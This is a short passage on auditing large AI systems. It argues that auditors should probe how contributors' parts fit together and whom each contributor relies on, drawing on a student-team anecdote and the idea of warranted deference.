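No single person understands every part of a large AI system, so Bodkin and colleagues let different contributors answer different questions. This is reasonable, but a team can have an expert on every part and nobody who knows how the parts work together. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code at first, but none of them could explain why they had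 made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

Auditors should therefore ask questions that involve several people's work, such as what happens to the scoring program if another group changes the format of its data. Under a rule that Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference, a person may rely on a colleague's understanding if she knows what part it plays in the whole and has good reason to trust it. Auditors could ask each contributor which colleagues she relies on and for what, then question those colleagues. This would expose any part of the system that everyone assumes somebody else understands.
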